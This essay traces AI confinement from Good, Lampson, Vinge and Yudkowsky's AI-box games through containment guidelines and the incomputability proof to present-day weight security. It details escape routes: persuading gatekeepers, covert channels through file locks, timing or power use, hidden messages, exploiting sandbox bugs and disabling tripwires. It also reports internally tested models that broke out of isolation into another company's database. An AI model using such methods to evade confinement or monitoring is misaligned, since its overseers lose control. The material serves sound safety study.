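# How restricting powerful AI changed from boxing a superintelligence to structured access and weight security

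## What a restriction on an AI system protects, and against whom

Restrictions on artificial intelligence (AI) limit what an AI system can do, who may use it, or who can obtain a copy of it. Some are physical, such as running a program on a computer with no internet connection. Others are commercial, such as a developer selling a model only to customers it has approved, and many are ordinary computer security measures. The fears of the people who design these restrictions have changed a great deal over the decades, as two cases show.

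Boxing, or confinement, means keeping a machine that thinks faster and better than any human in a sealed room, where it can only exchange typed text with a person at a terminal. Writers on the subject call the person with the power to let it out the gatekeeper. The operators fear what the machine will say. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, described this arrangement in 2002 as a proposal that other people made to him: keep the AI in "sealed hardware" until its programmers are convinced that it is safe. He objected that a superior mind could talk the gatekeeper into letting it out, writing, "Humans are not secure." In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible*, he allowed that it might also do something more inventive than persuade.

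In the other case, a company keeps a finished model in a data centre and sells the public the use of it. The company wants the model to talk to strangers, but its security staff fear that somebody will copy the weights, the file of numbers that stores the model's abilities. The American research organisation RAND (2024) studied this danger at length and described the weights as the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work. *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, a May 2025 statement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes more than 100 security controls around such files. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them.

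### Weights, and what it takes to run a model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are made up of layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. A weight is the strength of one connection between two units. The weights are set by training, not by a programmer. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by more than 100 experts, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting weights contain whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming.

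Running the trained model, which engineers call inference, is separate from training and takes much less computation. Software loads the weights into the chips' memory and splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes the tokens through the layers, combining them with the weights at each step, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An ordinary conversation does not change the weights.

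A thief would want the weights because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan for how its layers connect, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. RAND also had practical reasons for concentrating on the weights. Many employees have to know the architecture, and an engineer can memorize it. Training data often comes from public sources. The weights, by contrast, fill a very large file that few people ever need to read in full.

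Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published for anyone to download in July 2026, gives an idea of the size. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (the weights plus a smaller number of other learned values), of which 104 billion are used to produce any one token. In compressed form, the parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte each. The chip maker AMD fitted them on eight of its data-centre processors in a test that did not aim at peak performance. Moonshot itself recommends at least 64 processors, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. Either way, a home computer cannot run the model, and RAND's first prerequisite is a larger obstacle than the price per token suggests. A stolen copy of a model this size is worth little to a hobbyist with a laptop, but a great deal to a state or company with its own data centre,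 or to anyone able to rent space in one unnoticed.

The size of the weights also helps the defender. Sending 1.56 terabytes out of a building takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and about two weeks at ten megabits per second. Anthropic's limit on outbound data relies on this arithmetic, since a thief must go undetected for longer when the permitted flow is slower. In 2025 the company called its version preliminary and said it expected, over time, to reach limits tight enough to make an undetected theft very difficult.

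### Using a model and holding a copy

Training can continue after the developer has finished. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which shifts the weights towards a particular task. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer training a general model further on a large collection of radiological images. Developers also use fine-tuning for safety, for instance to train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. A refusal learned this way exists only in the values of the weights, so a person who can alter the weights can train it away.

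Most users cannot alter a model's weights because they never receive them. They reach the model through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests over the internet to the developer's servers. The model runs on those servers, which send back only the answer. The developer can therefore pass each request and answer through a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous content. It can also keep records, close accounts, and correct a fault for every user at once. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported a case from 2026 in which Anthropic found customers using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned and reported them. Anthropic could do this because the conversations took place on a system it oversaw.

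These controls don't bind a person who holds a copy of the weights. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, compared a model to a helper when he spoke to CBS News. Some companies control every interaction a customer has with the helper, while others let the customer take it home. Once a customer has the weights, no classifier runs unless they install one, and the developer can't read a record of their use or close their account. Cappos called the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". That is a little strong, since Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove them, but it holds for determined users, who are the people a safeguard against weapons has to stop.

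Several other positions lie between these two, and Bengio and colleagues arrange them as a scale. The scale starts with models that no outsider can access, followed by models offered in a chat application, models offered through an API, and models that customers can also fine-tune through an API. Next are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and finally models whose developers publish the training data and code as well. A developer can reverse most of these kinds of access by closing the service, but it cannot reverse the publication of weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

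A company that sells API access must keep the model's weights on machines that are always connected to the internet, because customers expect an answer at any hour. RAND counts this among the main constraints on protecting the weights.

The model described so far only turns text into text. An agent is a model that surrounding software, called scaffolding, has connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory or the controls of a computer. The scaffolding gives the model a goal, executes parts of its output as commands, returns the results to the model and repeats the cycle. In the sealed room, nothing happened outside until a person read the machine's words and decided to act on them. An agent's scaffolding acts on the model's words directly. Developers restore some of the lost separation by sandboxing the agent, which means limiting its access to the internet or to files. A sandbox serves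 much the same purpose as the sealed room, but what gets out is usually controlled by software instead of by a person, as in the 2002 proposal.

### Threat models and four questions

Security engineers begin from a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, what they could reach and how. Without one, nobody can tell whether a barrier is good enough. Anthropic included such a model in its 2025 statement, aiming its controls mainly at "sophisticated non-state actors", which includes capable criminal groups but not foreign intelligence services. In December 2026, *No one is safe* (2026), an article on the Greek news site ProtoThema relaying the *Financial Times*, reported that assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third level of RAND's five-level scale. That rating implies that the two companies can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage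 by the most capable states. The report relies on two unnamed people. If they are right, whether the companies' defences are adequate depends on which threat model is used.

Four questions draw out the threat model behind any restriction, including those whose designers never wrote one down.

| | The machine in the sealed room | The weights on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the feared party? | The AI itself | People who might steal the file: criminals, disloyal employees, foreign states |
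| What does the restriction protect? | Everyone outside the room | The developer's investment, and the public, whom a thief could harm with a copy free of safeguards |
| Where does the barrier stand? | Around the machine, with a person at its one opening | Around the file, while the model's answers go out to customers |
| What counts as failure? | The AI gains influence outside that its keepers did not intend | A usable copy leaves the developer's control |

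Anyone who judges a scheme for boxing an AI has to decide beforehand which outcomes count as an escape. Yudkowsky drew up rules for a role-playing test in which one person played a boxed AI and another played its gatekeeper. The AI won only if the gatekeeper freely chose to release it. Tricking him into typing the words of release did not count, and neither did persuading him to accept the blueprint of a manufacturing device that a real AI could obviously have used to get loose. The rules were this strict because Yudkowsky wanted to test a single claim about persuasion. The operators of a real facility would have to count the blueprint as a disaster, even if they never chose to release the AI.

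Weight theft is easier to define but harder to notice, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the model keeps serving customers as before. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. This is only limited reassurance, since the most capable thieves would also be the least likely to leave traces or publish what they took. RAND had already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Those leaks became known because the copies circulated in public.

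Limiting outbound data can slow the theft of a model's weights, but it does little to stop a model from persuading its gatekeeper. Two hours of typed conversation takes up tens of kilobytes, tens of millions of times less than the weights of Kimi K3, so a limit that would delay a thief for weeks would let through every argument the model could make. A sealed room would protect the weights very well, since nobody could copy terabytes unnoticed through a cable meant for typing, but the model could not serve customers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and if a model's words were the danger, each of them would have to resist its persuasion, as the gatekeeper would.

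Developers also restrict what a model may tell its users, and here the four questions have different answers. The restriction guards against customers and protects the people they might harm. The barrier stands between a customer's request and the model's answer, and it fails if the customer gets dangerous help. Anthropic's statement separates "deployment measures" against misuse from "security controls" against theft, but the two depend on each other. Filters on a server restrain only people who have to use that server, so a thief who takes the weights also gets past every measure against misuse. A developer that wants to control its customers therefore has to protect the weights too, even if it doesn't care about the money it spent on training.

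In 2026, restricting a powerful AI usually means controlling who may use the model and protecting its weights. These measures mostly guard against people, whereas writers who discussed the sealed room were afraid of the machine. There is still reason for that fear. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* reported that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing internally had left their isolated environment and broken into another company's database. No thief or outside customer was involved. History partly explains how guarding the weights replaced confining the AI, though it is not obvious that one idea grew out of the other. The change also had a downside, which depends on what the sealed room would have protected that guarding the weights does not.

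## Confining a superhuman machine, and the first objections (1965 to 2002)

The earliest writers on superhuman machines hoped the machines would cooperate, and did not propose confining them. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, predicted that a good enough machine would design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, which might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

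Good (1966) developed the idea in a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo noted that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

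Under the proviso, people would have to trust the machine before they could control it, but a machine that was only pretending to be docile could give advice that served its own ends. Its makers would need a way to tell whether it was really docile, or a way to limit what it could do while they checked its advice.

### Lampson's confinement problem

By the early 1970s, computer engineers were trying to limit much simpler programs. Many users shared one large computer, and a user might run someone else's program on his own private data. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, called the user the customer and the program the service (Lampson, 1973). Engineers already knew how to keep a service from reading files it didn't need, but Lampson wanted to stop it from passing on the data it had to read.

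Suppose a firm runs its payroll through another company's tax program. If the program miscalculates the tax, the firm can use the wrong figures as evidence to demand its money back, but it will probably never find out if the program secretly sends the salary data to that company.

Lampson listed ways this could happen. The program could remember the salaries until its owner next used it, write them into a file that the owner could open, or send the owner a message. It could also hide them in the bill, for instance in the last digits of the amount. Restricting the form of the bill would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

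Two of Lampson's examples, which he credited to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, were harder to spot. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A service can exploit this by holding a file open to signal a one and leaving it closed to signal a zero. The owner's program reads the bit by checking whether it can open the same file. The service uses a second file to announce that a bit is ready, and the owner's program uses a third to acknowledge it. The service can send any message this way without writing anything to a file. In Fraser's other example, the service switches between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk, and a program running at the same time detects the resulting changes in the computer's speed. This signal is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get the message through as long as the effect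 is not zero.

He sorted the leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places where the service can leave a trace for another program to read, such as the file that is open or closed. Legitimate channels carry information the service is supposed to send, such as the bill. Covert channels, such as the load on the computer, were never meant to carry information.

Forbidding the service to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but Lampson found this rule "quite impractical", because even a harmless-looking request to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead letting a confined program call programs the customer trusted, and confining any untrusted program it called. To close the legitimate and covert channels, the customer would decide in advance what went into them. The customer would calculate the bill from published prices, and the service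 could accept the amount or refuse the job. The operating system would hold the program to an agreed pattern of activity, slowing it down or adding pointless disk operations where necessary. Lampson admitted that this might take a lot of computing resources, and that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might prefer to cap the rate of the covert channels. Steven Lipner was more pessimistic in a 1975 reply. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that closing the storage and legitimate channels would hardly affect a computer's efficiency, but closing the covert channel would impose an "unreasonable performance penalty".

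A cap on the rate at which data can leak protects a large secret far better than a small one. At one bit per second, a small firm's salaries would leak within a day, while the weights of Kimi K3 would take almost 400,000 years.

Lampson's problem is therefore closer to protecting weights than to boxing a superhuman AI. The threat is a person who wants the data, and the restriction fails if he gets a copy. Lampson also assumed that the customer could safely read the service's answer. He set aside the danger that a service might not do what its owner advertised, because he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program. Anyone who questions a superhuman machine through a terminal faces this danger, since its answers could put him at risk even if every covert channel were closed.

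### Drexler's proposal and Vinge's reply

The proposal to confine a superhuman machine and use its work is associated with the American engineer K. Eric Drexler and his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which is mainly about nanotechnology, the construction of machines molecule by molecule. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, summarised the book's position on AI as being that superhuman intelligences would be available in the near future, and that people could confine them in a way that let their results be examined and used safely.

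Drexler had a similar plan for dangerous molecular machines. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes the sealed laboratory he outlined, in which a researcher could build anything. A wall one centimetre thick is ten thousand times as thick as a device one micrometre across, so it would hold the device about as well as a wall kilometres thick would hold a person. A spark of static electricity would be enough to burn the device up. In a letter introducing the anniversary edition of his book, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) recalled another safeguard. Sensibly designed replicating machines would need specially prepared materials, which would make them "useful but harmless".

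These safeguards work on matter, and a researcher can read measurements from a sealed laboratory without letting the device out. But a boxed AI's useful product is information, which has to leave the box to benefit anyone. Drexler's proposal for AI therefore depends on the inspection, and assumes that people can check a result they could not have produced. Sometimes they can. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number is difficult, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to check the answer. A new drug or a complicated machine is much harder to check, since it may pass every test the inspectors think of and still do something they did not look for. The inspectors would also have to avoid using any result they couldn't check, even if it promised to cure a disease or win a war.

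Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, replied at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. He expected machines or enhanced humans with greater-than-human intelligence to appear between 2005 and 2030. He thought Good had avoided the most disturbing consequences of his own argument, because an ultraintelligent machine would not be a tool of humans any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He called confinement "intrinsically impractical".

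Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked at home, with only a limited data link to masters who thought a million times more slowly. Ten minutes of the masters' time would give the prisoner about 19 years to plan. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way to escape after some years. He called a mind of this sort, human in quality but much faster, weakly superhuman. He supposed that it would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but even one week would give it about 19,000 years of thought.

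The example is persuasive because the prisoner needs no talent that the audience lacks. But his speed helps him very little if he needs to learn the layout of the building or try a lock, because his link to the outside runs at his masters' speed. If they take a minute to answer a question, he waits almost two years. Vinge assumes that there is a way out and that the prisoner can find it mostly by thinking. This is most plausible if he can escape by persuading a person, because he could spend a year on the wording of each sentence.

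Vinge distinguished the fast prisoner from a strongly superhuman mind, which would be better than a human one in kind as well as speed. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. A strongly superhuman machine might be as far beyond its keepers as they are beyond a dog, though Vinge admitted he could not say precisely what such a mind would be like.

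The dog example also shows a limit to the argument about the prisoner. A dog would not work out how to pick a lock, however fast it thought. Whether a weakly superhuman machine escapes therefore depends on whether its box has a flaw that a clever person could find with enough time, and engineers could look for such flaws in advance. They could not rule out escape by a strongly superhuman machine in the same way, because it might use a flaw that no human would recognise. Vinge's case against the box is that its builders could never be confident that it had no such flaw, though he did not show that one must exist.

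Vinge also considered building rules into the machine's mind as another form of confinement. He argued that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous machine. This objection holds even if the machine never defeats its rules, because people would build a rival without them. Vinge thought a ban would fail for the same reason. Even if every government were in deadly fear of the technology, its military and economic advantages would ensure that somebody developed it.

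The competition argument also assumes that effective safety rules always noticeably reduce a machine's ability, and that rivals cannot agree to accept that loss. The popularity of current models that refuse dangerous requests seems to be evidence against Vinge's argument, although he could reply that a rule is not strict enough to be effective if a determined user can train it away. He did not extend the argument to the box, but it applies there just as well, because a company whose machine can only type answers to one cautious person will struggle to compete with a company whose machine does the work directly.

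Vinge's bibliography includes Drexler's book but no work on computer security. Vinge and Lampson both used the word "confinement", but that is weak evidence that Vinge took the idea from Lampson.

### The AI-box experiment

Vinge did not say how his prisoner would get out. In 2002, Yudkowsky devised a role-playing test of one route, persuading the gatekeeper. He offered to play the AI against people who believed they could not be persuaded. The two players would type to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper did not release him.

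The game tested Yudkowsky's claim that a mind far beyond the human level could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. The gatekeeper, by contrast, could not imagine how even such a mind could persuade him once he had decided. Yudkowsky played the game in March 2002 with Nathan Russell, for $10, and in July with David McFadzean, for $20. Both gatekeepers let him out.

Before these games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the detailed rules afterwards, as a guide for later tests, and said that he had followed the rules for the AI's player in both games. The AI's player may lie and use any argument inside the game, however unethical, but he may not offer the gatekeeper money or threaten him in real life. The gatekeeper may be as stubborn or illogical as he likes and may step out of character, but he has to keep talking until the time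 is up and make his decision alone.

Another rule lets the AI's player decide the result of every experiment that takes place within the story. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI can produce one, and the gatekeeper may not announce that it killed the patients. If he examines the AI's source code, he sees whatever the AI's player says he sees. Yudkowsky's reason was that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. But the rule removes the independent inspection that Drexler's proposal relied on. The game tests whether a person can resist persuasion through conversation alone, so we can learn little from it about a laboratory whose staff can check the machine's claims themselves.

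Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome. This protects both from embarrassment and stops sceptics from reading the winning argument and deciding that it would not have worked on them. But it also prevents anyone from finding out whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument that would matter in a real facility or to one that worked only because they were playing a game, so a designer could not use the two victories to train better gatekeepers. Hal Finney, a reader of Yudkowsky's page, suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how firm he was at the start. That would have strengthened the evidence while keeping the conversation secret.

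Yudkowsky later reported in *Shut up and do the impossible* that he had played three more games, for stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped. In total, he had won three of five games against volunteers. He had already described the results on his original page as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

If a person says no argument could persuade him to open the box, and then opens it for a human opponent after a few hours, that one anecdote refutes his claim. A machine that argued better than Yudkowsky would presumably have done at least as well against him. Yudkowsky's two losses show only that some people can resist one human for one evening, and the box could still fail against a real AI, which might have months and a series of gatekeepers. On the other hand, we can't estimate from five games how often a trained guard would give way. Nobody was in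 danger if the gatekeeper gave in, and a person may be much more willing to lose an interesting game than to risk a catastrophe.

The strict rules also make the gatekeeper weaker than he would need to be. Yudkowsky suggested variants with several gatekeepers, including some in which the AI had to convince them all. If an AI had a one in ten chance of persuading each of three gatekeepers, independently of the others, it would persuade all three once in a thousand attempts. Anthropic's requirement that two people authorise access to its weights relies on the same reasoning. But if any one of the three could open the box alone, the AI's chance would rise to about 27 per cent. The gatekeepers might also influence one another, so that the first to be convinced would help convince the rest.

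Outside the game, the AI might escape by persuading someone who had no authority to release it. Yudkowsky mentioned a night janitor with a mobile phone, whom the game's rules exclude. A careful laboratory could keep janitors away from the terminal and give its gatekeepers no means of opening the box. But people would still have to read the AI's answers and act on them, and the AI could try to persuade those people to build something or run a program on another computer.

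## Attempts to design a workable box (2010 to 2021)

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a box with no gatekeeper for the AI to talk to. He suggested creating the first human-level and superhuman systems inside a simulated world, where they could act freely but could not affect anything outside. Researchers would watch each system and give it access to the real world only once they were satisfied that it was benign. In the ideal version, which Chalmers called the leakproof singularity, the laws of the simulated world would prevent anything from leaving it.

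Chalmers then argued that this ideal was impossible, or at least pointless. A simulation is of no benefit unless someone observes it, and observing it lets information out of the box to affect the observer. The researchers would also have some way to give the system more access, because many of its benefits would depend on that access. A superintelligence that knew enough about its observers could therefore get out without addressing them, by behaving in whatever way would make them release it.

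To prevent this, the researchers would have to stop information from getting in as well as out. Chalmers advised against talking to the systems or giving them human texts, from which a superintelligence could work out human psychology. Even then, quirks of the simulated world might reveal something about its designers. He concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would.

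### Oracles and the price of a short answer

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. According to the *Oracle AI* reference page on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning, they covered physical boxing, the manipulation of staff, the choice of safe questions and utility indifference. Utility indifference means designing an AI's goals so that they give it no reason to cause or prevent some event, such as its own shutdown. They found that even an oracle presented "considerable challenges".

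An oracle may have a motive to manipulate people even if nobody gave it one. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, argued that most oracles would want more control over the world and would seek it through the content of their answers. Suppose an oracle earns a point whenever one of its forecasts comes true. If it predicts that a bank will fail, frightened customers may withdraw their money and bring the bank down. The oracle would then have earned its point by causing the failure, without lying or leaving its box.

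Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, responded to Chalmers in 2012 with a paper on "leakproofing" the singularity. He treated the task as a version of Lampson's confinement problem, with the AI in place of the untrusted program, and used Lampson's distinction between legitimate and covert channels. The AI's answers travel through a legitimate channel, which its keepers cannot close without losing the answers, so Yampolskiy looked for ways to narrow it. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes a strict form of this idea, in which the AI answers only a small number of yes-or-no questions and the system shuffles the answers before releasing them, so that the AI cannot use them to manipulate its keepers.

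A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so ten answers can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences. A chemist with 1,000 candidate battery materials could therefore find the one the oracle considers best in ten questions, by asking whether it is in the first half of the list, then whether it is in the first half of what remains, and so on. But the oracle could not suggest a material missing from the list, explain its choice or warn the chemist that she had asked the wrong question.

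A report can do all of this. If its writer chose each word freely from a list of 1,024, each word would carry ten bits, as much as the chemist's ten answers combined, and a thousand words would carry 10,000. Grammar rules out most sequences of words, so suppose a readable report carries half as much. That is still 500 times as much information as the ten answers, and the number of different reports the oracle could write would have about 1,500 digits. Some of those reports might describe a better battery, but a channel wide enough to carry them could also carry reports that might persuade the chemist to connect the oracle to the internet.

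An oracle restricted to a narrow channel can still send extra information through the timing of its answers. If it can choose when to answer, and an observer can distinguish 1,024 different delays, each delay carries ten more bits than the keepers intended to allow. This is a covert channel in Lampson's sense. The keepers could close it by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

Even a perfectly enforced limit of ten bits protects the chemist only from persuasion. If one of her 1,000 materials gives off a poisonous gas after a year of use, a hostile oracle can recommend it as easily as the best one. Like the inspectors in Drexler's proposal, she is safe only if she can check the results she uses.

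In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had worked on the 2012 oracle paper, distinguished two ways to control an AI. Motivation selection tries to give it goals that serve people, while capability control limits what it can do whatever its goals are. Boxing is one form of capability control. The others are incentives, which make the AI depend on a reward that people control; stunting, which runs it on inferior hardware or gives it inferior data; and tripwires, which shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises this scheme.

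Bostrom found weaknesses in all of these methods. An AI that works for a reward may not trust people to notice that it has done the job or to deliver the reward. People get no benefit from an AI if they seal it in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and never communicate with it. But the methods can support one another. Babcock and colleagues pointed out that an AI with full control of its hardware might remove its tripwires, whereas a container with internal barriers could keep it from disabling them or even learning what they were.

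### Containers for testing

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, gave the box a more modest purpose, which was to contain a system while it was being tested. They expected the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, to be an experimental system with bugs, and perhaps more capable than its makers had planned. Its makers would need to test it, but even the tests to find out whether it was safe to test might be dangerous.

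They illustrated the danger with an AGI whose only goal is a high score in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. It would start by running and jumping, then explore everything else that affected the score, including errors in the game's code. Human players have used such errors in Mario games to skip to the end and even to run their own programs through the game. An AGI that did the same could set its score to 2,147,483,647, the largest score the game's memory can hold. If the software that passed the score to the AGI had room for larger numbers, the AGI would have a reason to break into that software too. It would then be running its own code on an ordinary server, from which it might discover the internet and many other games of Mario with low scores.

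In this story, the AGI escapes because each barrier it breaks raises its score. Nobody gave it the goal of escaping or tried to keep it from talking. A gatekeeper would not help, because the AGI never asks anyone for permission.

Babcock and colleagues required a container to keep the researchers' observations trustworthy as well as prevent escape. They reasoned that an AGI that knew it was being tested would probably want to pass, even if it lacked the quality being tested for. If a programmer pauses the AGI to inspect its memory, she must see the computation it was really performing, not a display it has prepared for her. The AGI must have no direct control over the logs of its activity, and it must be unable to remove the tripwires or study them in detail.

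Three more requirements come from ordinary laboratory practice. Researchers must be able to repeat a test with the same inputs and get the same result, so they can investigate strange behaviour. They must be able to restore the hardware completely after a test, so the AGI must never be able to alter the permanent software built into a device. Tests running at the same time must not be able to exchange information. The container also has to block every unintended channel to the outside, including radio interference and deleted files that remain on a disk. Disconnecting the computer from the internet (air-gapping) blocks the most obvious channel but does not protect test records.

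No software available in 2016 met all these requirements. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues reported that every major tool they had examined for isolating programs had suffered a critical security flaw within the previous two years. They proposed nesting several different tools, with alarms between them. An AGI that got through one layer would set off an alarm, giving its developers a chance to shut it down before it got through the next.

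They also sorted containment measures by how much trouble they caused the developers.

| Category | Cost to developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | About as much as adopting a new piece of software | Network firewalls, software sandboxes, an off-switch within reach |
| Medium | A noticeable loss of speed or convenience | Erasing what the AI has learned about its researchers between runs, specialised hardware, outside supervision tested by drills |
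| Heavy | A severe loss of performance or usefulness | A few shuffled yes-or-no answers, running the AI entirely on encrypted data, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

Earlier work, including Yampolskiy's own, had concentrated on heavy measures because it assumed a superintelligence that could exploit any flaw. Babcock and colleagues shared Vinge's worry about competition and thought rival projects would find these measures too burdensome. They thought responsible developers might accept medium measures once they knew they were close to human-level AI, provided the costs stayed within the same order of magnitude. Developers who thought they were still far from it would accept only light measures. Researchers might also break a container themselves by disabling an essential part to get around an inconvenience.

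The guidelines also covered threats from people. An employee might release an AGI for ideological reasons, and a laboratory with a working prototype would probably attract spies. These concerns slightly resemble those of later work on weight security, though Babcock and colleagues mentioned spies mainly because they could undermine the container. Most of the guidelines dealt with the AGI's attempts to escape, which might include hiding messages in pictures or varying its calculations so that a graph of its electricity use spelled something out.

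They also recommended keeping books on psychology, negotiation and computer security away from the AGI, which they thought feasible because researchers would control everything it learned from. They recognized that an AI would need information about people to learn what people value, and that the same information would help it manipulate them. This safeguard is hard to apply to current language models because developers train them on enormous quantities of human writing. A model therefore has the information that Chalmers and Babcock wanted to withhold before anyone decides how to confine it.

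### The proof that containment is incomputable

Even with a perfect box, keepers who want to let an AI act only when its actions would be harmless need a method for telling harmless programs from harmful ones. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program, because such a method would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually finish or run forever. The British mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would finish, and then did the opposite. The second program would run forever if the prediction was that it would finish, and finish if the prediction was that it would run forever, so the prediction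 would be wrong either way.

Alfonseca and colleagues begin by assuming that a perfect harm detector exists. They write it as Harm(R, D), where R is any program and D is any input. It always finishes, and it returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" if not. They then take any program T with any input I, and build a new program around them called HaltHarm, which has two steps:

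1. Run T on I, with no connection to the outside world.
2. When T has finished, carry out a procedure that harms people.

T is isolated during the first step, so it cannot hurt anyone then. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the second step and harms nobody. If T halts, HaltHarm moves on to the second step, which harms people. HaltHarm is therefore harmful if and only if T halts on I.

Applying the harm detector to HaltHarm would then reveal whether T halts, without running HaltHarm. The detector would return "true" if T halts and "false" if it does not. Since this would work for every T and I, the detector would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so a perfect harm detector cannot exist.

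For example, T could search the even numbers above two, one after another, for one that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stop if it finds one. The mathematician Christian Goldbach conjectured in the eighteenth century that no such number exists, and nobody had proved or disproved this when the paper appeared. The detector would have had to settle Goldbach's conjecture to judge whether this version of HaltHarm was dangerous.

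The theorem is about computer programs in general. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one operation available to it harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case. The Max Planck Society, the German research body where two of them worked, announced the result under a broader headline, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

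The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge disputed this kind of reading. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the core of the argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers have proved that much more complicated programs work as intended.

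Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that such proofs work only for restricted kinds of program, and that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. CSER replied that even an AI better than people at everything they routinely do would not need to run arbitrary programs, and that its designers could build it not to. Current systems fall on both sides of this dispute. A language model calculates each token in a fixed number of steps, so that calculation always ends. If its scaffolding lets it write and run code, it comes much closer to the machine in the proof, although its developers can still stop any program that exceeds a time limit.

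The proof also applies only to a detector that always answers and is never wrong. Keepers could use a more cautious detector, which blocks every program it cannot prove harmless in the time available. It would block the Goldbach program and many harmless ones, but it would let no harmful program through as long as its proofs were sound. A detector that blocks everything would also be perfectly safe. Alfonseca and colleagues count neither as a solution, because they define a machine as containable only if the method also lets it act when it is harmless. Their theorem therefore rules out combining complete safety with complete usefulness, but it does not establish how much of one the keepers must give up for the other.

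The paper's claim narrowed between versions. The 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, under the same title, claimed that containment was impossible in principle. The version published in 2021 referred instead to "total containment" and added that approximate methods might, in the best case, make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. This is a large concession for most purposes but a smaller one for a superintelligence. A detector that made one mistake in a million decisions would be excellent by the standards of ordinary software, but if it judged a million actions a day, it would let a harmful one through or block a harmless one about once a day.

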